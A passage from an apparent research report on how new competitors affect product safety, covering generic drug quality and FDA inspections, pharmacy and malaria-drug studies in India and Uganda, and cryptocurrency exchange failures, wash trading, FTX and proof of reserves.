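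The opposite results make sense if competition leads managers to spend less on manufacturing, which causes more serious defects, and also makes them reluctant to recall a product when they have a choice. Companies issue nearly all recalls voluntarily, but they have much less discretion over dangerous defects. If this explanation is right, a drop in minor recalls is a bad sign. However, the study found an association, and something else could affect both competition and recalls. For example, popular drugs attract more manufacturers and also have more users who might notice a defect.

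In Joon Noh, Ball and three colleagues published the most disputed of these studies in 2025. The FDA treats where generics are made as confidential, so they worked it out from drug labels. They compared 1,284 drugs from emerging economies, 93 percent of them from India, with 1,159 equivalents from advanced economies, according to Rheumatology Republic's *Imported generic drugs come with greater risks*. Each pair had the same active ingredient, form (such as a tablet) and route into the body. Ball told the Senate that the Indian drugs had over 50 percent more reports of serious adverse events than American equivalents. The Kelley School of Business reported that these events included hospitalization, disability and a few deaths, and that drugs long on the market accounted for the difference. Older generics usually have the lowest profit margins, so this finding fits the theory that price pressure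 leads manufacturers to skimp on quality.

The reports of harm in the FDA's database don't prove that a drug caused it. Ball argues that random errors in the reports couldn't have produced such a strong result, but the errors may not be random. If the cheapest version of a drug tends to go to sicker patients, it will have more adverse events even when its quality is just as good. An alliance of 23 Indian drug companies replied that generics from both countries have to meet the same approval standards and that Indian factories face far greater scrutiny, according to Deccan Herald's *Indian generic drugs meet global standards, quality not region dependent*. Ball's study also compares places of manufacture, so it doesn't show what happened to a market when a new firm entered.

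The American evidence is stronger on the newcomers than on how incumbents responded. The 1989 scandal and Ranbaxy's plea concern the entrants' own conduct, which is part of the composition effect. The recall study comes closest to measuring a response effect, but its main result combines recalls by newcomers with recalls by companies already selling the drug. None of this evidence shows that brand-name manufacturers became less careful because generics arrived.

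### What FDA inspectors can and can't see

Since buyers can't judge a factory, they rely on the FDA to do it. The FDA must approve a factory before a company can make drugs there for the American market, and inspectors return later to check conditions. This oversight has become harder as production has moved abroad. In the early 2000s, about 15 percent of the factories that made generics for Americans were overseas, and by 2020 more than 80 percent were.

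Ball says the FDA has traditionally inspected American factories with little or no warning but has given factories in India and China weeks or months of notice, partly because inspectors need visas. In that time a factory can clean up or hide its problems. In a recent FDA pilot program of unannounced inspections in India, the odds that a factory would receive the worst rating were nearly 250 percent higher than at the same factories' earlier, announced inspections, according to a working paper by Ball and three colleagues. A factory with a 10 percent chance of the worst rating at an announced inspection would have about a 28 percent chance at an unannounced one.

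Because the comparison is within the same factories, differences between good and bad companies don't distort it. But the announced inspections came first, so some factories may have become worse in the meantime. Inspectors may also have been stricter during the pilot.

Familiarity with a factory can weaken inspections too. In The Conversation's *Recalls of medical devices and drugs are up*, Ball describes a 2017 study of FDA inspections he did with two colleagues. An inspector's rating predicted later recalls only if the inspector had never visited the factory before. Ball estimates that the FDA could send a new inspector each time for less than $1 million a year.

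### A pharmacy chain enters Hyderabad

The best evidence that a newcomer can raise quality comes from pharmacies rather than drug makers. In 2010 the pharmacy chain MedPlus had more than 250 stores in Hyderabad, India, and wanted to open in 18 more neighborhoods there. Over the next year it found suitable premises in only seven. *The Market for High-Quality Medicine* (Bennett and Yin, 2014) compared existing pharmacies in those seven neighborhoods with pharmacies in the other eleven and in two similar ones. The two groups had started with almost the same drug quality, prices and number of customers.

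MedPlus bought directly from manufacturers, while small Indian pharmacies usually buy from several wholesalers, any of which may be careless or corrupt. It also advertised itself as a cheap, high-quality seller. Customers couldn't test its tablets, but they could recognize the name and see that the stores were clean and air-conditioned. A chain also has more to lose than a single shop, because a scandal at one store could drive customers away from all of them.

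Bennett and Yin sent mystery shoppers to 100 existing pharmacies to buy two common antibiotics, ciprofloxacin and amoxicillin. The shoppers let the pharmacist choose the brand and returned a few days later for more, because the laboratory needed 30 tablets of each sample. The laboratory checked whether the tablets contained 90 to 110 percent of the stated dose, whether at least 80 percent of the drug dissolved in time, and whether the tablets weighed about the same. Bennett and Yin repeated the test a year later, after the chain had opened its stores.

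| Change at existing pharmacies, 2010 to 2011 | Chain entered | Chain did not enter | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples that met the Indian standard, all brands | 0 points | −4.3 points | 4.3 points |
| Samples that met the standard, brands from smaller makers | +5 points | −15 points | 20 points |
| Price, all brands | −2% | +0.5% | −2% |
| Price, brands from smaller makers | −7% | +5% | −12% |

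The MedPlus chain prevented a decline in quality more than it caused an improvement. Heat and humidity damage antibiotics, and 97 percent of days were hot and humid during the second round of tests, up from 54 percent in the first. Pharmacies near a new MedPlus store maintained their quality anyway. The difference between them and other pharmacies was largest among brands from smaller manufacturers, where pharmacists have the most choice over what to stock. With only 20 neighborhoods, the exact figures are uncertain, and the 2 percent fall in overall prices could easily be due to chance.

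The pharmacies had good reason to respond, because over two years their number of customers stayed about the same in the neighborhoods that MedPlus entered but rose by about a quarter elsewhere. UCLA Anderson Review's *Quality and Price*, a summary of the version that Bennett and Yin published in 2019, reports that the pharmacies became choosier about suppliers and bought from fewer wholesalers. They didn't improve by installing air conditioning or hiring better staff. Local people also rated the smaller brands more highly after the chain arrived, so they seem to have noticed some of the change.

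An average of about 1.1 other pharmacies per neighborhood opened in both groups, so the difference between the groups seems to have come from the chain rather than from simply adding a new shop. The wholesale market probably doesn't explain it either, because the seven new stores made up less than 0.2 percent of the city's pharmacies.

A chain's reputation doesn't necessarily improve everything a pharmacy does. In *The rise of chain pharmacies in India*, Miller (2018) used actors who posed as patients and found that chains and independent shops gave similarly substandard care at prices that weren't significantly different. Miller tested how staff treated patients, whereas Bennett and Yin tested tablets. A chain can improve its stock by changing suppliers while its staff still give customers drugs they don't need.

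### Genuine malaria drugs in Ugandan villages

An experiment in Uganda tested the same idea by randomizing where the newcomer entered. In *Can Good Products Drive Out Bad?*, Björkman Nyqvist, Svensson and Yanagizawa-Drott (2020) worked with Living Goods, a charity that recruits local women to sell medicine in their villages. They randomly chose 49 of 99 villages to get a saleswoman with genuine malaria drugs, priced 20 to 30 percent below those in local shops. About nine months later, mystery shoppers bought malaria drugs from 93 shops. The researchers shone a laser at six pills from each shop and compared the reflected light with that from a genuine pill.

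In villages without a saleswoman, 37 percent of shops sold at least some fake malaria drugs, counting badly deteriorated genuine drugs as fake. Where a saleswoman had arrived, the share was less than half as large. The shops' prices were also about 16 percent lower, and families were about 20 percent less likely to believe that their nearest shop sold fakes. Use of the drugs rose by about 30 percent.

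Customers couldn't recognize the fakes by sight. When ten people inspected the packaging and pills, their guesses explained only 3 percent of the variation in quality. Customers also had trouble learning from experience, because many people who buy malaria drugs have some other illness. In a Kenyan study that Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues cite, only 38 percent of adults who sought malaria treatment at drug shops had malaria.

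Suppose that 38 of every 100 customers have malaria, that genuine pills cure all of them and fakes cure none, and that half of the other 62 recover whatever they take. Then 69 of 100 people recover with genuine pills and 31 with fakes. A customer who initially thinks there is a 37 percent chance that a shop sells fakes, and then doesn't recover, should raise that estimate to only about 57 percent, so many customers would buy from the shop again.

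A seller that everyone trusts makes it easier for customers to learn whether other shops' drugs are genuine. If a neighbor with the same fever recovers after buying from the saleswoman, the shop's customer has a better reason to suspect the shop's pills. In Björkman Nyqvist and colleagues' model, a dishonest shop must then sell better drugs or lose its customers. Another ordinary shop would have less effect, because nobody would know whether its drugs were genuine either.

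The experiment also has weaknesses. The researchers bought only one dose from each shop and didn't test the shops' drugs before the saleswomen arrived. They estimate that entry reduced the number of shops selling fakes by 63 percent, or by 46 percent after allowing for differences such as how many shops each village had at the start. They can't say how much of the improvement came from shops that changed their drugs and how much from bad shops that closed. Living Goods is a charity, so a company that had to make a profit might not have kept its prices as low.

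### When a reputation raises quality

The Indian and Ugandan studies are stronger evidence of a response effect than the record of AI labs or US airlines, because they compare incumbents that faced the newcomer with similar ones that didn't. Both found that incumbents facing the newcomer sold better drugs and charged less for at least some of them. These markets probably differ from American generics mainly in whether customers can connect quality with a particular seller.

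A customer in Hyderabad chooses a pharmacy and can return to it or try another, while an American patient usually receives whichever manufacturer's version of a drug the pharmacy has in stock. A generic maker that improves its factory therefore gets little credit from patients, and a new competitor can win business from it mainly by offering pharmacies a lower price. This competition pressures makers to cut any spending whose benefit buyers can't see, including spending on quality.

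Regulation was also weaker in India than in the United States. India's drug regulator once took so long to test samples from pharmacies that many had expired. Where official checks are this weak, a trusted seller can improve quality a lot. American manufacturers already have to meet stricter rules, so a careful newcomer might have raised quality less. Incumbents in the two studies could also respond unusually quickly, because a shop can change its supplier in a week, while a manufacturer may have to rebuild a production line.

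### Ratings and independent tests

If the problem is that buyers can't see quality, showing it to them might lead manufacturers to compete on quality instead of price. In 2022 a committee of the US National Academies, which included Ball, recommended that drug labels show the country of manufacture and a measure of quality. The FDA already scores factories by risk to decide which to inspect, and Ball believes it could turn those scores into a simple rating.

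In a 2025 working paper, Ball and four colleagues tested how quality ratings affect people's choice of drugs, with thousands of participants, including pharmacists. When participants saw only where a drug was made, they strongly preferred American drugs to Chinese and Indian ones. When they also saw a rating of up to five stars, the rating mattered more to them than the country. They preferred a five-star Indian or Chinese drug to a three-star American or Canadian one, which suggests that a good Indian manufacturer would benefit from being rated.

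But choosing a drug in an experiment is easier than choosing one at a pharmacy. Insurers and wholesalers decide much of what a pharmacy stocks, and a five-star version may not be available. The ratings also have to be accurate. If they rely on announced inspections, a factory that is good at hiding its problems could earn five stars, and its competitors would have a new reason to hide theirs.

Testing the drugs themselves avoids some of this. At a June hearing of the Senate Special Committee on Aging (2026), a witness said independent chemical testing had reached in weeks a conclusion that had otherwise taken years. Hospital groups can afford such tests, though individual patients can't. A $5,000 test on an order of 100,000 tablets would add 5 cents to the price of each. That is little for a cancer drug, but it would double the price of a 5-cent tablet, so buyers of the cheapest generics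 would probably have to share results. Testing is also less reliable for sterile injectables, because a laboratory that checks a few vials can easily miss contamination in the others.

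## Cryptocurrency exchanges

For most of the 2010s, almost anyone with a website could open a cryptocurrency exchange, where people buy and sell Bitcoin and other digital currencies. Airlines and drug makers, by contrast, need a government's approval before they can sell anything. Hundreds of companies opened exchanges, and few governments set a legal minimum for how they treated their customers.

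An exchange also works much like a bank. Customers send it dollars or coins, and it credits their accounts but usually keeps the coins itself. Anyone who has the secret codes that control the coins can move them, and nobody can reverse the transfer. If the coins disappear, deposit insurance usually won't replace them.

A safe exchange holds every coin it owes its customers, protects the coins from theft, including by its own managers, and publishes accurate trading figures. The figures matter because customers prefer a busy exchange, where they can sell quickly at a good price. Customers can't easily check whether an exchange does these things.

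### How often exchanges failed

*Beware the Middleman* (Moore and Christin, 2013) followed 40 Bitcoin exchanges and found that 18 had closed by January 2013. *Revisiting the Risks of Bitcoin Currency Exchange Closure* (Moore, Christin and Szurdi, 2018) was a larger study of the same subject. *Cryptocurrency Exchange Closure Revisited (Again)* (Mukherjee and Moore, 2022) extended the record to 822 exchanges, including many that traded other currencies.

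| Study | Exchanges | Closed | Breached | Customers of closed exchanges, where known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moore and Christin | 40 | 18 (45%) | 9 | 5 exchanges repaid nothing, 6 said they had repaid |
| Moore and colleagues | 80 | 38 (48%) | 25 | 6 repaid nothing, 5 repaid part, 5 repaid in full |
| Mukherjee and Moore | 822 | 327 (40%) | 32 | Not studied |

Customers didn't always lose money when an exchange closed, and in most cases nobody knows whether they did. Moore and colleagues counted both hacks and losses caused by an exchange's own negligence or dishonesty as breaches. Bitomat, a Polish exchange, reportedly lost about 17,000 of its customers' bitcoins by restarting a server incorrectly.

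Bigger exchanges were less likely to close, but they are also richer targets, and in the first study they were more likely to suffer a breach. Moore and Christin estimated that an exchange that had operated for a year had a 20 percent chance of a breach if it handled 275 bitcoins a day and a 70 percent chance if it handled 5,570. The link between size and breaches disappeared in the larger study, which compared exchanges quarter by quarter, so it may not have been real.

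Size was a poor guarantee of survival. In the first study's model, Mt. Gox, by far the largest exchange in early 2013, was about half as likely to close as a typical exchange, but it collapsed a year later.

Moore and colleagues also found that exchanges with few competitors lasted longer. Exchanges that did nearly all their business in a national currency offered by at most one other exchange had 91 percent lower odds of closing in a given quarter. Thin profits may have pushed the others out of business. But careful exchanges can also close, and competition can drive out bad firms.

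Customers could learn little about an exchange's safety from its visible security features. Among 20 breached exchanges with usable records, at least 15 had already offered two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. It helps protect a customer's account but does not stop an employee or a hacker from emptying the exchange's own wallets.

### Fake trades that bought a higher ranking

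Customers who couldn't judge security often chose an exchange from a ranking website. The best known, CoinMarketCap, ranked exchanges almost entirely by the trading volume they reported. An exchange could raise that figure by trading with itself, a practice called wash trading that is illegal in most established financial markets.

Cong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Crypto Wash Trading*, looked for fake trades in 448 million transactions on 29 exchanges from July to November 2019. They used three tests:

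- In many natural sets of figures, about 30 percent of the numbers start with a 1 and fewer than 5 percent with a 9. Invented trades often break this pattern.
- People like round numbers. On Bitstamp, a licensed exchange, 16 percent of trades between 0.015 and 0.025 bitcoins were for exactly 0.02. No unrounded size in that range exceeded 3 percent. Programs that generate fake trades tend to pick random sizes.
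- In ordinary markets, very large trades become rarer at a predictable rate as their size increases.

The three exchanges with a New York license passed every test. More than half of the 26 unregulated ones failed at least half of the tests.

To estimate how much trading was fake, Cong and colleagues compared round and unrounded trades. Suppose a licensed exchange has 70 unrounded trades for every 30 round ones. If an unlicensed exchange reports 10 round trades and 90 unrounded ones, we would expect only about 23 of the 90 to be genuine at the same ratio, so the other 67 are probably fake. The real calculation applies this reasoning to trading volume instead of the number of trades.

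| Exchanges | Estimated share of volume that was fake |
|---|---|
| Licensed in New York (3) | No systematic faking found |
| Unregulated, with the most web traffic (10) | 53% |
| Other unregulated exchanges (16) | 82% |
| Unregulated, more than five years old | 48% |
| Unregulated, less than five years old | 81% |

These figures are uncertain. If honest trading programs are more common on unregulated exchanges, the method wrongly counts some of their trades as fake. Allowing for differences between exchanges, such as age and web traffic, lowers the average share of fake trading on unregulated exchanges from over 70 percent to about 61 percent. Amiram, Lyandres and Rabetti (2021), in *Competition and Product Quality*, put the average at 19 percent, but they assumed that the least suspicious exchange for each pair of currencies faked nothing, so their estimate is probably too low.

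Younger exchanges had a worse record than older ones, which suggests that new entrants lowered the industry's average standard by joining it. However, some of the gap may exist because the exchanges that cheated most rarely survived for five years.

Cong and colleagues estimate that an exchange that faked 70 percent of its volume climbed more than 25 places in CoinMarketCap's ranking, and perhaps as many as 46. Seventeen of the unregulated exchanges got over 30 percent of their web visits through CoinMarketCap, so a higher rank brought in real customers. Honest newcomers sank in the ranking. CoinMarketCap and a rival site later changed their rankings to rely less on reported volume.

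Honest companies may be more willing to apply for a license, so the licensed exchanges' clean record doesn't prove that the license made them honest. China's ban on exchanges in September 2017 provides a somewhat better test. Several exchanges moved abroad, mostly to places with stricter rules such as Hong Kong and Singapore. Amiram and colleagues found that signs of faking fell much more at these exchanges than at others already operating in the region. The move may have changed their customers as well as their regulator, but the result fits the view that rules reduced cheating.

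### What exchanges did when a rival arrived

In theory, competition could make an exchange more or less honest. Customers with other options can punish a dishonest exchange by leaving. But competition also reduces the profit an exchange can expect in later years, so the exchange has less to lose by ruining its reputation.

Amiram and colleagues tested this with data on 41 exchanges and more than 1,700 currency pairs, such as Bitcoin and Ether. They scored each exchange every month for signs of fake trading in each pair. When another exchange began to offer a pair, scores rose at exchanges already trading it by a modest 0.14 to 0.22 standard deviations. The increase was slightly larger when the two exchanges had many pairs in common. When a competitor stopped offering a pair, scores fell.

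This is direct evidence of a response effect, and it points toward a race to the bottom. However, "entry" here means that an exchange, which may be years old, starts listing a pair. A surge of interest in a currency could also both attract new competitors and give every exchange a stronger reason to cheat. The researchers controlled for general changes over time and many features of each pair, but they couldn't choose at random which pairs got a new competitor, as the researchers in Uganda did with villages. The published version, *Trading Volume Manipulation and Competition Among Centralized Crypto Exchanges* (2025), still concludes that more competition goes with more faking.

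Customers eventually punished exchanges that faked trades. Exchanges that faked more trading over three months had higher estimated fee income, while those that faked more over twelve months had lower income and fewer web visitors. For a new exchange that may not survive its first year, the early gain could easily matter more than the later loss.

### FTX, the exchange that advertised safety

Sam Bankman-Fried co-founded FTX in 2019 and presented it as the responsible exchange. FTX advertised itself during the 2022 Super Bowl as a safe and easy way to get into crypto, and Bankman-Fried urged Congress to regulate the industry. FTX's website also carried a study by his trading firm, Alameda Research, on whether exchanges' reported trading volumes were genuine.

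The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which sued Bankman-Fried for fraud, said in *Samuel Bankman-Fried* (2023) that he had emphasized FTX's sophisticated automated systems for controlling risk to investors. In a statement quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *SEC Drops the Hammer on Sam Bankman-Fried* (2022), the SEC alleged that FTX had nonetheless secretly exempted Alameda from some of those controls and given it a nearly unlimited line of credit from customers' money. The SEC (2023) said Nishad Singh, one of FTX's lead engineers, had written code that let the money go to Alameda.

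A competitor helped expose FTX's missing customer deposits. In early November 2022 the news site CoinDesk reported that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a token FTX had created. Changpeng Zhao, who ran Binance, the largest exchange, then announced that Binance would sell its holding of the token. FTX's customers rushed to withdraw their money, and FTX couldn't pay them all. It filed for bankruptcy on November 11. The CFTC (2022), which regulates American commodity trading, put the missing deposits at more than $8 billion.

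John Ray, who took over as chief executive that day, had also managed Enron after its collapse. Fortune (2022) reported that he told the court he had never seen "such a complete failure of corporate controls". A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud in November 2023. FTX's customers were eventually promised more than the dollar value of their accounts on the day of the bankruptcy, partly because its administrators sold a stake in Anthropic for about $1.3 billion. But the customers missed most of Bitcoin's later rise in price.

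FTX's customers had no practical way to discover the exemption, because it was in private software and their account pages still showed the right balances. About 90 American investors, who could have demanded much more information, invested about $1.1 billion. Accounting firms had audited FTX's finances, and one later settled SEC charges over the quality of its work.

Any exchange could advertise automated risk controls, whether or not those controls applied to everyone. As with generic drugs, a careful competitor was unlikely to win customers by being safer. A safety claim that outsiders can't check may even help a careless entrant more than a careful one, because the careless firm can attract customers without paying for the precautions.

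### Proof of reserves and what it leaves out

As FTX collapsed, Zhao called on all exchanges to publish proof of reserves, evidence that they hold the coins they owe. Binance, OKX, Crypto.com, Bybit and others did so within weeks or months. This safety practice spread quickly between competitors without a law requiring it, as Amodei's race to the top predicts. According to Mukherjee and Moore, 49 of the 134 exchanges with data on this point offered some proof of funds by the end of 2022. Their study had no such data for the other 688 exchanges, so the share across the industry may have been much lower.

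Kraken, an American exchange, commissioned such a check in 2014, and researchers had published more complete methods by 2015. But most exchanges adopted the practice only after a competitor's failure frightened their customers.

In a typical proof, the exchange first shows that it controls certain wallets, whose contents anyone can see on the public record of transactions. It then combines all its customers' balances into a single code, in a way that lets each customer check that the total includes their own balance without seeing anyone else's. If the wallets hold at least as much as the total, the exchange appears able to repay everyone.

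A proof of reserves usually leaves out what an exchange owes to anyone but its customers. Suppose an exchange holds 100,000 bitcoins, 20,000 of which it borrowed from a lender the day before the proof, and owes its customers 95,000. It owes 115,000 altogether and is 15,000 short, but the proof shows a surplus of 5,000. Most proofs also describe a single moment, so the exchange could return the borrowed coins the next day.

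A badly designed proof might have missed the shortfall at FTX. Suppose customers' balances come to $15 billion and an insider has overdrawn an account by $8 billion. If the exchange subtracts the overdraft, it appears to owe only $7 billion, and every customer who checks still finds the right balance. A good design doesn't allow negative balances, but customers have to know to ask about this. Mazars, an accounting firm that had prepared reports for Binance and other exchanges, stopped in December 2022 because it worried about how the public understood them.

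Customers probably did not move to safer exchanges after FTX failed. Many moved their coins into wallets they controlled themselves, which protects them from a dishonest exchange but not from losing their access codes. Binance's share of trading rose in the following months, although it published less about its finances than Coinbase, a publicly traded company that must publish audited accounts. A year after FTX failed, Binance pleaded guilty to breaking American money-laundering and sanctions laws and agreed to pay $4.3 billion.

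Licensed exchanges had not attracted many customers before FTX's failure either. According to Cong and colleagues, regulated exchanges handled under 3 percent of reported trading in mid-2022. Unregulated exchanges had faked an average of 77.5 percent of their volume in 2019. If they were still faking that much in mid-2022, regulated exchanges would have handled about 12 percent of genuine trading.

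### The Bybit theft and the new licensing rules

On February 21, 2025, hackers stole about $1.5 billion in Ether from Bybit, an exchange founded in 2018. It was the largest cryptocurrency theft on record, and the FBI blamed North Korea. The hackers had broken into the computer of a developer at Safe, a company whose wallet software Bybit used. They altered what Bybit's staff saw on their screens, so the staff approved a transfer that looked routine.

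Bybit had been publishing proof of reserves for more than two years, but this did not prevent the theft. The exchange survived. Competitors lent it coins, it kept honoring withdrawals, and within days it published a new proof that it again held everything it owed. Competitors had some reason to help, since another failure like FTX's could have frightened their own customers.

The European Union had begun to impose a legal minimum two months earlier. Since December 30, 2024, its Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has required new exchanges to get a license. Existing ones could continue under national rules until July 1, 2026, at the latest. A licensed exchange must keep customers' coins separate from its own, and may not use them for itself or trade for its own profit on the platform it runs. It is liable for customers' coins that it holds and loses through its own fault, including in a hack.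 These rules address what went wrong at FTX much more directly than proof of reserves does.

A crypto company needs a license from only one member country to serve the whole EU, so one lenient regulator can lower the minimum standard for all of them. In July 2025 the EU's securities regulator criticized Malta for licensing a company before resolving some important questions about it.

In 2025 the US Securities and Exchange Commission dropped its lawsuits against Coinbase and Binance for allegedly running unregistered exchanges. In July, however, President Trump signed the GENIUS Act, which regulates stablecoins, digital currencies whose issuers promise to redeem them at a fixed value, usually one dollar. Issuers must back every coin with safe assets such as cash or short-term government debt, and an accounting firm must examine their reserve reports each month. The act doesn't set similar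 rules for the exchanges where people trade those coins. A separate bill to regulate exchanges, the CLARITY Act, passed the House of Representatives the same month.
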